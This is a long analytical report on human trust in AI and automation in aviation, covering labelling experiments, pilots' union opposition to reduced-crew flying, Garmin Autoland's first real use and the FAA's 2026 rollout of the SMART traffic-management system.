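This is the best evidence that a label can change how carefully people check a machine's work, but it comes from a subgroup of about 290 people split between three conditions. Their companies also tended to be larger and keener on AI. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE) mentions that the AI team member was called "Alex-3" while the tool had no name, so the personal name may have contributed to the effect. A summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, an article by some of the same researchers, gives the fall as 18% but does not mention that it applied only to a subgroup.

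Suppose the effect carried over to the invented storm example, where the aid gives 12 wrong answers per hundred. A controller who caught 44% of them would let 6.7 through, and one who caught 37% would let 7.6 through. Changing only the aid's name would then make a difference of about one wrong decision per hundred.

### Telling people why an aid might err

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, varied what people knew about an automated aid's mistakes. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated detector. At first they expected it to be reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong, for example because a shadow can look like a human shape.

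The explanation increased both trust and reliance, which corrected excessive distrust of a good detector but also encouraged students to rely on a poor one. It probably made the detector's mistakes seem understandable without helping students much to recognise the next one.

A more specific explanation might have worked better. For example, if an airline told pilots that its aid is much less accurate in storms, they would know when to be careful. Telling them only that it "can misread weather data" might reassure them after an error, but it would not give them that information. The controller in the invented example needed it to accept advice only in ordinary conditions, which gave better results than accepting everything.

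*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on advice from systems described as more accurate. This extra reliance is justified only if the stated accuracy figure is true and applies to the situation in which people use the system.

### Giving up on an algorithm after an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied people who saw a good algorithm make mistakes. In some of the experiments, participants estimated American states' ranks by number of departing airline passengers. They could earn money for accuracy and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises the finding as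 people losing confidence faster after an algorithm's error than after the same error by a human.

Abandoning an algorithm is a mistake only if the alternative is worse. The British controllers who criticised Hawk and Falcon were comparing them with qualified colleagues, and neither agent had passed a trainee exam. Professionals do not always abandon a tool after seeing it fail, since controllers have kept using conflict alerts despite many false ones. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, also concludes that the evidence challenges simple accounts of algorithm aversion. People may over-rely on bad systems as well as underuse good ones.

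*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing larger changes made little difference. Using the adjustable model also improved participants' forecasts, because the model was better at forecasting than they were and small adjustments did little damage.

In air traffic control, a small adjustment can make a safe solution unsafe. If the solution was a 15-degree turn and a controller trimmed it to 10 degrees, the two aircraft on crossing paths would come just inside the 5-mile minimum. Designers could let controllers adjust a solution but have the system recalculate the distance and mark any unsafe change. Being able to adjust advice can also make people more comfortable with it without making it better, as with the pilots who edited a diversion aid's criteria until it recommended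 their favourite airport.

### What the public thinks

Passengers don't accept or reject clearances, but their attitudes may influence what airlines and governments are willing to introduce. *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) reports a Project Bluebird survey of 988 people chosen to represent the UK population by age, gender and race. Participants read about AI in air traffic control and in driving, where it served as a tool, a trainee under human supervision or a manager in full control. They rated their trust in the human and the AI from 1 to 10, then again after learning of a failure that had since been fixed.

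These are the estimates for the version in which AI was a tool:

| | Air traffic control, before | Air traffic control, after | Driving, before | Driving, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the human | 8.8 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Trust in the AI | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

People trusted a human controller more after a failure than they trusted the AI before one. The paper is inconsistent about which lost more trust. It was the human according to the results section, but the AI according to the discussion. By these estimates, the human lost slightly more in air traffic control (1.5 points against 1.3) and the AI slightly more in driving (1.2 against 1.0). These differences are too small to support a general claim either way.

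The AI's role affected trust much less than whether the operator was a human or a machine. Compared with the tool version, the trainee version lowered trust by 0.26 points in air traffic control, and the manager version lowered it by 0.32 points in driving. The gap in trust between human and AI operators was 2.5 points in air traffic control and 1.8 points in driving. The small effects of role cannot be attributed to wording, because the roles also gave the AI different amounts of control.

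Participants generally blamed the AI more than the human, except when the human supervised an AI trainee. By contrast, few of the aviation professionals in EASA's survey held the human planner accountable for a digital controller's failure. A controller supervising an AI could face more blame from the public than from colleagues, although the two surveys described different jobs and asked different questions.

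The public's answers are also weak evidence of whether controllers would use an AI system well. The participants had read a short description, whereas the controllers in the Bluebird study had watched the agents work and could point to particular faults. Public opinion may matter more for how an airline advertises its technology. Medical Economics reports a similar problem in healthcare, where 1,276 American adults rated a doctor as less competent and trustworthy if an advertisement mentioned AI, even when the AI was for administrative work.

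### The FAA's tools and EASA's teams

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) lists avoiding personification as a guiding principle. It treats AI systems as tools, which keeps responsibility with the people who design and use them. The roadmap describes the agency's approach and is not a binding regulation. The "assist, not replace" message that accompanied the FAA's 2026 rollout of an AI system called SMART is consistent with describing AI as a tool.

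EASA's guidance uses "human-AI teaming" for level 2 systems, in which the AI cooperates or collaborates with a person. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* quotes the agency's definition of cooperation at level 2A, where the system "works to help the end user accomplish his or her own goal", but that could equally describe a good tool. At level 2B, the system can take the initiative, so "teaming" describes a real change in how people and machines divide the work. The guidance isn't binding, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on proposed rules that use the same terms.

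The regulators disagree less than their wording suggests. The EUROCONTROL paper uses EASA's terms but warns that advanced language models can make users feel they are dealing with a person, which could matter in safety-critical work. EASA's proposal would also forbid systems that create attachment. An airline could therefore follow EASA's rules on teaming without giving its software a human name or personality.

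No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling an AI system a "tool" or a "teammate" changes how much pilots or controllers trust it. The closest is the small study that presented some advice as a colleague's and some as a machine's, but the five controllers rejected too little of it to compare the two. In EASA's survey, the scenario on teaming drew the fewest refusals, but no respondent saw the same system described as a tool.

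The error-catching results so far favour the FAA's wording only weakly, because they come from office managers checking documents. Treating AI as a colleague may have another drawback. In a survey of the same managers, those whose leaders described AI as an employee or teammate were more optimistic about it, but they also worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how the company would use it. The wording may not be the cause of this correlation, since leaders who talk about AI employees may also be more likely to cut staff.

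An experiment on wording would be fairly easy to run in aviation. Researchers could give air traffic controllers the same conflict-resolution aid with the same planted errors, call it a tool for half of them and a teammate for the rest, and count how much good and bad advice each group accepted. Repeating the test after several weeks of use would show whether the label still mattered once controllers were familiar with the aid.

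### How large the effects are and how long they last

Labels usually change attitudes only slightly. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people gave health information an average trust score of 3.80 when it was labelled as coming from human professionals and 3.67 when it was labelled as coming from AI, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Trust was highest for AI-written information labelled as human and lowest for human-written information labelled as AI, so the label mattered more than who wrote the text.

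People's attitudes may also change without their behaviour changing. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

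The warning reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the type of trust. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who didn't see it 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The warning did not make people significantly less sure that they were in the right, or significantly more willing to repair the relationship. Personal disputes are very different from flying, but a cockpit notice saying "AI can make mistakes" could likewise lower pilots' scores on a trust questionnaire without making them check the AI's advice.

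These experiments mostly recorded first reactions, so nobody knows how long the effects last in regular use. Experience with a system can change trust far more than the labels did. F-16 pilots' trust in Auto GCAS rose from moderate at best to very high within three years, without a change of name. However, the label "AI employee" affected only managers whose companies had already made AI part of their formal structure. A label that an organisation repeats every day and builds into its procedures might therefore have more effect than one that people read once.

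Few of these experiments can show whether wording changes how well trust is calibrated, because most did not record which advice was wrong. In those that did, the label "AI employee" led some managers to miss more errors, and a general explanation of mistakes increased reliance on both good and bad detectors. Unlike a name, a clear statement of where the aid tends to fail could help a pilot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, as long as the pilot can recognise those situations in flight.

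## Pilots' unions and reduced-crew flying

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies an airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Pilots' unions oppose eMCO as unsafe. It could also reduce the number of pilots airlines need. A manufacturer might overcome doubts about the automation by building a better system, but that would not reassure pilots worried about their jobs.

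Much of the automation involved in reduced-crew flying is conventional. Manufacturers have not told researchers enough about their planned systems for them to determine how much AI the systems would contain.

### One pilot in the cruise or one pilot throughout

Under eMCO, both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes simulator trials with solo shifts of 150 minutes, which included time for the resting pilot to wake up fully and get a briefing. Pilots already fly alone for shorter periods, for example when a colleague takes a planned nap of up to 45 minutes.

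Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would go much further, with one pilot alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing. EASA explains that European rules currently require two pilots at the controls of all commercial jets, and of other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

Rutten and colleagues expect the autopilot to stay on whenever a pilot is alone during eMCO. The aircraft would also have to avoid other traffic and begin an emergency descent by itself. If the lone pilot became incapacitated, it would have to detect this, wake the other pilot and keep flying safely until that pilot took over. Other software would check the lone pilot's decisions and help the returning pilot catch up on what had happened.

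SiPO would need all of this in every phase of flight, probably with help from staff on the ground. There would be no second pilot on board, so if the only pilot collapsed, the aircraft would have to land itself or someone on the ground would have to land it.

Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval of eMCO, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argued that crews could "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase". Manufacturers also point out that airliners are already highly automated. EASA requires them to show only that eMCO would be as safe as flying with two pilots.

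The financial case for eMCO depends on long flights, which often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns to rest. If two pilots could fly a route that now needs three, the airline would need a third fewer pilots on it, which would also ease any staff shortage. But Rutten and colleagues expect no such saving unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators plan to. Without that change, eMCO would bring airlines new equipment and training costs and little obvious financial benefit.

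### What the pilots' organisations want

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots across Europe, and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, published a joint paper on AI in December 2025. In it, they argue for calibrated trust in much the same sense as Lee and See. They want pilots to have "only an appropriate level of trust in each system", based on knowing how it works and where it fails. They object to regulators promoting trust in AI as "a branding exercise", and the experiments on wording partly support this objection.

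ECA and IFALPA's main demand is that AI offer pilots options, never a fixed outcome. They want pilots to see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in each, and to be able to override any automation that acts on them. They consider "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can trace, unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed a pilot.

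The icing experiment supports the demand for confidence information, but offering pilots options may achieve less than the unions hope. The diversion aid that drew pilots to Hanover could recommend up to three airports. A short list can steer a pilot almost as strongly as a single answer. The rule, taken literally, would also prohibit an AI system from rescuing an unconscious pilot, who cannot choose between options.

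ECA and IFALPA want training to preserve pilots' judgement and their ability to make decisions under stress. They also link human authority to liability, arguing that as long as pilots are accountable for a decision, they should have enough control over it and understand the system well enough to justify that responsibility.

Besides privacy, the unions want developers to use data from pilots' work only with the pilots' collective consent, and to compensate them collectively for its commercial value. The same paper also says manufacturers should not use such data commercially at all. A ban would leave no commercial value to share, so negotiators would have to find out whether the unions want a ban or compensation.

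The paper also says that monitoring of pilots' eyes, heart or brain activity should be voluntary. But eMCO would need some way to detect that a lone pilot was asleep or ill. Rutten and colleagues assume that pilots would not accept invasive sensors, which rules out several methods. The unions' position therefore makes it harder to build the equipment that might answer their safety objections. They may still be sincere, since many people in EASA's survey also refused bodily monitoring.

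### Safety arguments and job interests

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest airline pilots' union, leads the Safety Starts with 2 campaign with the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA). The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign in December 2026. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the workload when something goes wrong and can take over from one another. Sara Nelson, who leads an American flight attendants' union, calls the proposal to reduce flight crews "cost-cutting dressed up as progress".

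If eMCO were proved to be as safe as flying with two pilots, Ambrosi's argument would lose most of its force, but the threat to jobs would remain. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* openly describes this threat, calling reduced crews the leading edge of "automation-driven de-staffing" across aviation. At its 2024 congress, the federation resolved to oppose eMCO and any future cut in crew requirements, a commitment that does not appear to depend on the evidence about safety.

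Other demands serve both safety and pilots' economic interests. Continued practice makes pilots safer and also harder to replace. Payment for data is mainly an economic demand, but pilots who expect fair treatment may also be more willing to share data that could prevent accidents.

The unions' interest in protecting jobs is a reason to check their safety claims rather than dismiss them. Pilots know the work and would be on board if the automation failed. Manufacturers also have a financial interest, since they hope to sell reduced-crew aircraft.

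Weak evidence suggests that safety concerns also arise where there is no second pilot's job to protect. Alomar and Shafqat (2026), in *Enhancing Safety and Workload Management in eVTOL Cockpits*, surveyed 50 aviation professionals about electric air taxis, many of which are designed for a single pilot. The main challenge they identified was staying aware of the situation without a co-pilot. But the sample was small and included engineers as well as pilots, and the researchers recruited it through LinkedIn and personal contacts.

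### How EASA's contractors tested the idea

EASA commissioned a consortium led by the Dutch centre NLR to find out whether eMCO could be as safe as today's flying. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two sets of simulator experiments. They then asked what would change if one pilot were asleep in situations ranging from routine radio calls to fires and hijackings.

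| Safeguard | Two pilots at the controls | One pilot alone, the other asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing subtle incapacitation | 90 seconds on average in a 1971 simulation | No available instrument detects every kind |
| Getting help | Immediate | The woken pilot may be impaired for up to 35 minutes |
| Catching mistakes | Each pilot checks the other | The pilot checks their own work |
| Surviving a sudden pressure loss at 35,000 feet | Both pilots are awake to put on masks | The sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on a mask |
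| Using the toilet | The other pilot takes over | Healthy pilots go about every two hours, but a shift may last 150 minutes |

Cabin crew could check on the lone pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot became incapacitated at a random moment and the next visitor always noticed, the average delay in detection would be 7.5 minutes, five times as long as in the 1971 simulation. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

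Sudden and complete incapacitation is very rare, even among pilots aged 55 to 65. Drowsiness is a more common danger. In an Airbus A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Their workload was comfortable, but they were bored. Airbus's argument about rest therefore applies only to the pilot in bed, who may come back fresher while the one at the controls becomes more tired. The researchers could not say whether pilots would be better rested overall.

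The second experiment, in September 2024, used an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. One pilot dealing with a medical emergency alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. One case cannot show how often this would happen, but it is a clear example of how a second pilot can help. Many crews also did not keep to the planned recovery period after waking, and several pilots thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stay uninvolved in an emergency.

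Some results were more favourable to eMCO. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been flying alone. However, the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the result does not show how a pilot would handle a fire alone. The A320 experiment also had few participants.

### What the study supports

Rutten and colleagues conclude that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which supports the unions' main safety argument. They found that current technology cannot replace the second pilot in detecting incapacitation or catching mistakes, the two functions that Ambrosi emphasises.

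The study does not prove that extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) are dangerous or could never be safe enough. The comparison was with current cockpits, and the researchers could not judge how well manufacturers' planned systems would work because the manufacturers withheld details. Fatal accidents are also too rare for any simulator study to compare accident rates directly. Pilots' representatives accepted that the conclusion was "not a final verdict" in a statement reported in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) goes further than the evidence when it calls eMCO "a dangerous idea".

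Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that in January 2025 EASA moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030. This was five months before the agency published the study, though it may already have known some of the results.

EASA has since turned its rulemaking towards a "smart cockpit" for two-pilot crews, which could include systems that reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. Manufacturers would have to prove with data from normal two-pilot flights that such technology improves safety before EASA would reconsider smaller crews. The unions have therefore won a delay but have not secured a permanent ban.

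### An aircraft that landed itself

Garmin's Autoland is conventional automation for small aircraft. If the pilot can no longer fly, it chooses an airport, radios controllers and lands the plane. According to King Air Magazine, it won the 2020 Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, as the first certified system of its kind.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver. McMillin, in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*, reports that the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure and that the system then engaged and landed it. Two pilots and no passengers were on board, and nobody was hurt.

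Early reports suggested that the pilots had been incapacitated, but the aircraft's operator corrected this, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). Both pilots had remained conscious and capable. They had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The landing showed that the system could work in a real emergency, but not that the aircraft would have crashed without it.

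Autoland's automated radio calls nevertheless reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. A monitor for eMCO would have to detect incapacitation more reliably, because a false alarm would wake the resting pilot and a missed incapacitation could leave nobody flying.

No survey shows how pilots in general reacted. King Air Magazine describes excitement among private and business pilots, but it is written for owners of this aircraft, so its coverage is likely to be enthusiastic. In the pilots' forum thread *Garmin Autoland used in real emergency*, Marty_d (2025) thought the landing was "good to see". Another user joked that human pilots were becoming redundant. A third, on learning that nobody had been incapacitated, compared the landing to a publicity stunt, though that user doubted the story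 rather than the technology. These few comments cannot represent the profession.

### Purpose or risk?

Autoland and reduced-crew flying need some of the same abilities, but unions have campaigned only against reduced-crew flying. This suggests that pilots care more about a system's stated purpose than about its technology. Consistent with this, the ITF's aviation director supports AI and automation that help two pilots but opposes using them to replace one of the pilots.

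But Autoland and SiPO also differ greatly in risk, even if the technology is identical. Suppose an automatic system lands safely in 95% of cases after a pilot becomes incapacitated, while a healthy second pilot does so in 99.9%. These figures are invented, and they assume that no passenger can fly and that the system's failures are unrelated to the second pilot's:

| Who or what can land the aircraft | Aircraft lost per 1,000 incapacitations |
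|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 |
| Automatic system only | 50 |
| Second pilot only | 1 |
| Second pilot, with the automatic system as a backup | 0.05 |

Adding the system to a small aircraft with one pilot prevents 950 losses, while using it to replace an airliner's second pilot causes 49 additional losses. A pilot who cared only about safety would welcome the first use and reject the second. Under eMCO the second pilot would still be on board, so the risk would probably fall somewhere in between.

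A dispute over Embraer's automatic take-off system for its E195-E2 airliner helps to test the claim about purpose, because the system leaves both pilots in the cockpit. *Pilot Union Opposes Embraer's Auto Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) explains that the system raises the nose and flies the initial climb without pilot input. The pilots still steer the aircraft along the runway.

ALPA opposed Embraer's automatic takeoff system. In a letter to the FAA dated 27 November 2026, quoted in *Pilots' Union Opposes Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026), the union objected to "converting the pilot into a monitor" when a fast, skilled response might be needed. It asked how the system would handle engine failures and sudden changes in wind. It also wanted an immediate override and visual and audible alerts for malfunctions, whereas MCAS on the 737 MAX had no alert of its own. Brazil's regulator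 approved the system three days after the letter.

Pilots' unions may therefore oppose automation even when nobody plans to remove a pilot. ALPA might fear that automatic take-offs are a step towards smaller crews, but its published objections concern control, risk and the system's purpose. Embraer promotes the system partly as a way to carry more payload from short runways and improve airlines' profits. ALPA argues that Embraer and the FAA should first show that there is a safety problem to solve and that the system would measurably reduce it.

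The claim about purpose is partly right, but purpose and risk are hard to separate. A system's purpose affects its risk by determining what the system replaces and how often pilots depend on it. Autoland is for flights on which the pilot may be unable to act, while automatic take-off would change many ordinary flights that pilots can already handle. The evidence does not show that pilots would reject a system because of its purpose if the risks were the same.

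EASA's plan for smart cockpits may provide a better test. Airlines could introduce the same alertness monitor in two-pilot cockpits, some with a binding agreement not to use it to justify smaller crews and others without one. If pilots accepted the monitor much more readily with the agreement, their concern would be how airlines might use it later, since the monitor and the immediate risk would be the same. If they refused it in both cases, the more likely reasons would be privacy or doubts about whether it worked.

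## The FAA's 2026 rollout of SMART

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is an AI system for managing air traffic. It forecasts where traffic will exceed what the airspace or an airport can handle, and recommends changes to routes and departure times. It does not give pilots instructions or keep aircraft apart. Officials presented SMART in April 2026 and it launched that September, so American air traffic controllers had five months to organise a response, whereas pilots' unions have had years to organise against reduced-crew flying. The controllers' union says it had no part in the work on SMART.

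### What SMART does

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, describes how its output can lead to a changed flight:

1. The software looks for congestion before it develops.
2. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the results and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
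3. The command centre passes them to individual air traffic facilities.
4. Managers at each facility decide whether to act on them.
5. Controllers remain responsible for separating the aircraft.

The FAA hopes SMART will let more flights through stormy areas. The agency currently blocks off stormy airspace in large rectangular boxes, according to a government fact sheet quoted in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026). Storms are irregular and often leave narrow gaps that aircraft could safely use. With a better forecast, traffic managers could send flights through a gap instead of closing the whole box.

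SMART mostly deals with flights that have not yet departed, whereas the British agents Hawk and Falcon decide what each pilot should do next, which is closer to what most people would understand by "AI air traffic control". *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a two-page FAA fact sheet, calls SMART a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. SMART would probably be level 1 on EASA's scale, since it supports people's decisions and does not act by itself.

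The word "conflict" makes SMART sound more like an air traffic controller than it is. The FAA says SMART identifies "potential conflicts before they occur", but FAA head Bryan Bedford has also spoken of "scheduling conflicts" that lead to delays. A clash between two airlines' timetables, unlike a conflict between two aircraft, can make passengers late without endangering anyone.

SMART's mistakes could still affect controllers' work indirectly. If it recommended sending flights through a 20-mile gap between storms, and the gap then narrowed by 10 miles an hour, the gap would close in two hours, perhaps while some of those flights were on their way. Controllers would have to reroute each of them through crowded airspace. They would still keep the aircraft apart, as the FAA says, but the bad forecast would have made that harder.

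It is also unclear what kind of AI SMART uses. In October, lawmakers were still asking the FAA which models it contained. House Democrats worried that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information", a fault usually associated with generative models such as chatbots. Published descriptions of SMART sound more like a forecasting system, which could mispredict a storm without inventing information. Anyone deciding when to distrust its advice would need to know which kind of error to expect.

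### From a quiet project to a launch

The Air Current, a trade publication, reported that the FAA was "quietly developing" the software and that Bedford was personally leading the project. On 17 April 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy confirmed that Palantir, Thales and a startup called Air Space Intelligence (ASI) were competing for the work, according to AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*.

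Four days later, Bedford and Duffy discussed the plan at a public summit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Bedford called the FAA's existing traffic management systems "glorified calculators". According to FLYING Magazine, the new software might predict airspace conditions days, weeks or months ahead.

The FAA chose ASI on 22 June for a contract worth $875 million over 12 years. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the award, explains that the contract covers both SMART and a second system, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), though some news reports give the full amount as the price of SMART. FMDS is to become the command centre's core technology, balancing traffic against capacity, with SMART as an enhancement within it.

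That month, officials planned to begin in September with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to FLYING Magazine's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. By 18 September, the plan was to start with flights at Washington's three main airports. Kavi and Demirjian (2026), in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports*, reported that the FAA expected to deploy the system nationwide by 2028. It took much less time than that:

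| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | SMART starts around Washington | 0 |
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask the FAA to pause it | 18 |
| 13 October | House Democrats ask Congress's audit office to investigate | 22 |
| 10 November | The FAA extends SMART to all 22 en route centres | 50 |
| 13 November | A communications failure leads to a nationwide ground stop | 53 |
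| 24 November | 24 House Democrats ask for proof that the FAA validated the system | 64 |
| 30 November | Deadline the Democrats set for a reply | 70 |

### What the FAA told the public and what it told staff

Duffy's main message was that AI would assist controllers, not replace them. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, he answered "hell no" when asked whether AI would take over from a controller. At the launch, he said, "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America". Phillip Buckendorf, ASI's chief executive, told NPR in October that the AI does the computation while people "are the decider". Calling AI a tool fits the FAA's advice against personifying it.

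This message addresses a fear about jobs, which is part of what Lee and See call a system's purpose. But controllers could believe their jobs were safe and still want to know how SMART worked, how often it was wrong and what they should do with its advice. The day after the launch, Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* that the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), which represents about 14,000 controllers, complained that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART.

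Officials' accounts of who would use the system also changed. In April, Duffy said that "a controller will get a notice" suggesting a small change to an aircraft's path up to two hours before a conflict, according to AeroXplorer. The June announcement said controllers would be able to overlay weather and flight paths. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) described it at launch as a tool for traffic managers, and by November the recommendations were going to local management. Some of these accounts may describe later stages of the project, but a controller who had followed the news since April could reasonably have expected SMART's advice to appear on their screen.

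The FAA's critics called SMART an "AI air traffic control system". This exaggerates what it does, but the agency's publicity encouraged the description. The FAA promised "State-of-the-Art Air Traffic Control Software" in its contract announcement and used similar words in the headline of its launch release, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. As a result, officials had to keep explaining that SMART would not control traffic.

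#### How much notice staff had

In the 9 October letter, Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and other lawmakers wrote that front-line safety workers had heard about the rollout "mere days in advance or not at all". This left the workers no time to learn how the system worked or would fit into their jobs. The lawmakers attributed the claim to "several sources" whom they did not name.

Accounts of the training differ slightly. U.S. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whose district includes Reagan National Airport, said in *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026) that controllers had received no training on SMART before its launch at that airport. Three weeks later, the House Democrats wrote in their request for an audit that staff had received "limited training and information". Training may have begun in between, or the lawmakers may have heard from different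 people.

NATCA's statement is the best evidence because the union knows whether the FAA involved it, though the statement does not show what each controller or traffic manager knew. The reports of short notice are second-hand and come from politicians who oppose the administration, but the FAA could easily disprove them by publishing the dates of its notices and training sessions. Lawmakers asked for this information, including what notice the agency gave the unions.

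If facility managers decide on SMART's recommendations, the FAA may have thought it less urgent to train controllers. But controllers have to handle the resulting traffic. They also know things that may be missing from the 200 data streams, such as which routes become awkward when one of two aircraft arriving together is slow. The British controllers Procter and Rouncefield studied learned where their tools went wrong partly by swapping stories with colleagues. American controllers will find it hard to do the same if they cannot tell which changes came from SMART.

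### Who was reassured

Beyer is the clearest example of a critic the FAA partly won over. On launch day, he accused the agency of using constituents as "guinea pigs" and called for it to suspend SMART immediately. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that by 2 October "a good conversation" with Bedford had eased some of his worries.

A week later, Beyer helped lead the letter asking for a pause. In a statement quoted in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026), Beyer said the FAA must show that SMART was safe through controllers' feedback and independently verified testing, and tell the public the results. Beyer had asked for the same two kinds of evidence on launch day. Bedford's personal explanation evidently helped, but Beyer still wanted that evidence.

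Airlines supported SMART in public but were less sure about it in private. In June, Chris Sununu, who heads the trade group Airlines for America, called SMART "an encouraging step forward" and said airlines were working closely with the FAA on it. Three days before the launch, Politico published an article about airlines' "panic" over the tool. According to the lawmakers' letter, airline industry officials said in the article that parts of the technology were not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations". An AI-generated summary of Daleo's article describes the major airlines as largely supportive after the launch, but this is weak evidence that they had been reassured.

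An airline can want a system that cuts delays and still worry about using it too soon, especially if the system could change the airline's timetable. Airlines also depend on the FAA, so their executives have a reason to praise its projects in public and keep their doubts private.

Better evidence comes from Alaska Airlines, which already used ASI's technology. Its dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground, were sceptical at first. Bret Peyton, who works for the airline, said in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that "it took a while" to convince them that the software was a decision aid and would not "run rogue". This suggests that the FAA's message can persuade professionals when they can also use the tool and test the claim themselves.

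However, this account comes from the airline, not its dispatchers. The dispatchers also used the software directly, whereas most controllers encounter SMART only through other people's decisions. And a dispatcher plans flights for one airline. Unlike the FAA, Alaska Airlines does not have to consider whether a recommendation that suits it might move a delay to a competitor.

### Fifty days into a 90-day evaluation

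The FAA extended SMART to the whole country on 10 November, 50 days after its launch. The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, and 90 days from the launch would have been 20 December.

The FAA may not have seen this as breaking a promise. Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026) states that the agency planned to expand SMART nationwide "in the following 90 days". By that account, the 10 November date was on schedule, whereas by the letter's account the FAA cut the evaluation short by 40 days. Neither account fits the report that deployment would take until 2028. The agency could have prevented this confusion by publishing a plan for what would happen on day 90.

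The lawmakers had also asked what results would count as success and who would judge them. Ryan noted that the FAA's announcement on 10 November did not address their questions about testing and training. The agency may have had good answers, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether SMART passed its evaluation or the FAA went ahead without waiting for the result.

The 50-day autumn trial was also a poor test of a system meant to help with weather, because it missed the summer peak of thunderstorms and nearly all of the winter snow. If SMART is much less accurate in storms, like the aid in the invented example, a trial made up mostly of ordinary days would barely have shown it. Traffic managers may not discover the weakness until they use SMART in severe weather, such as a blizzard in Chicago.

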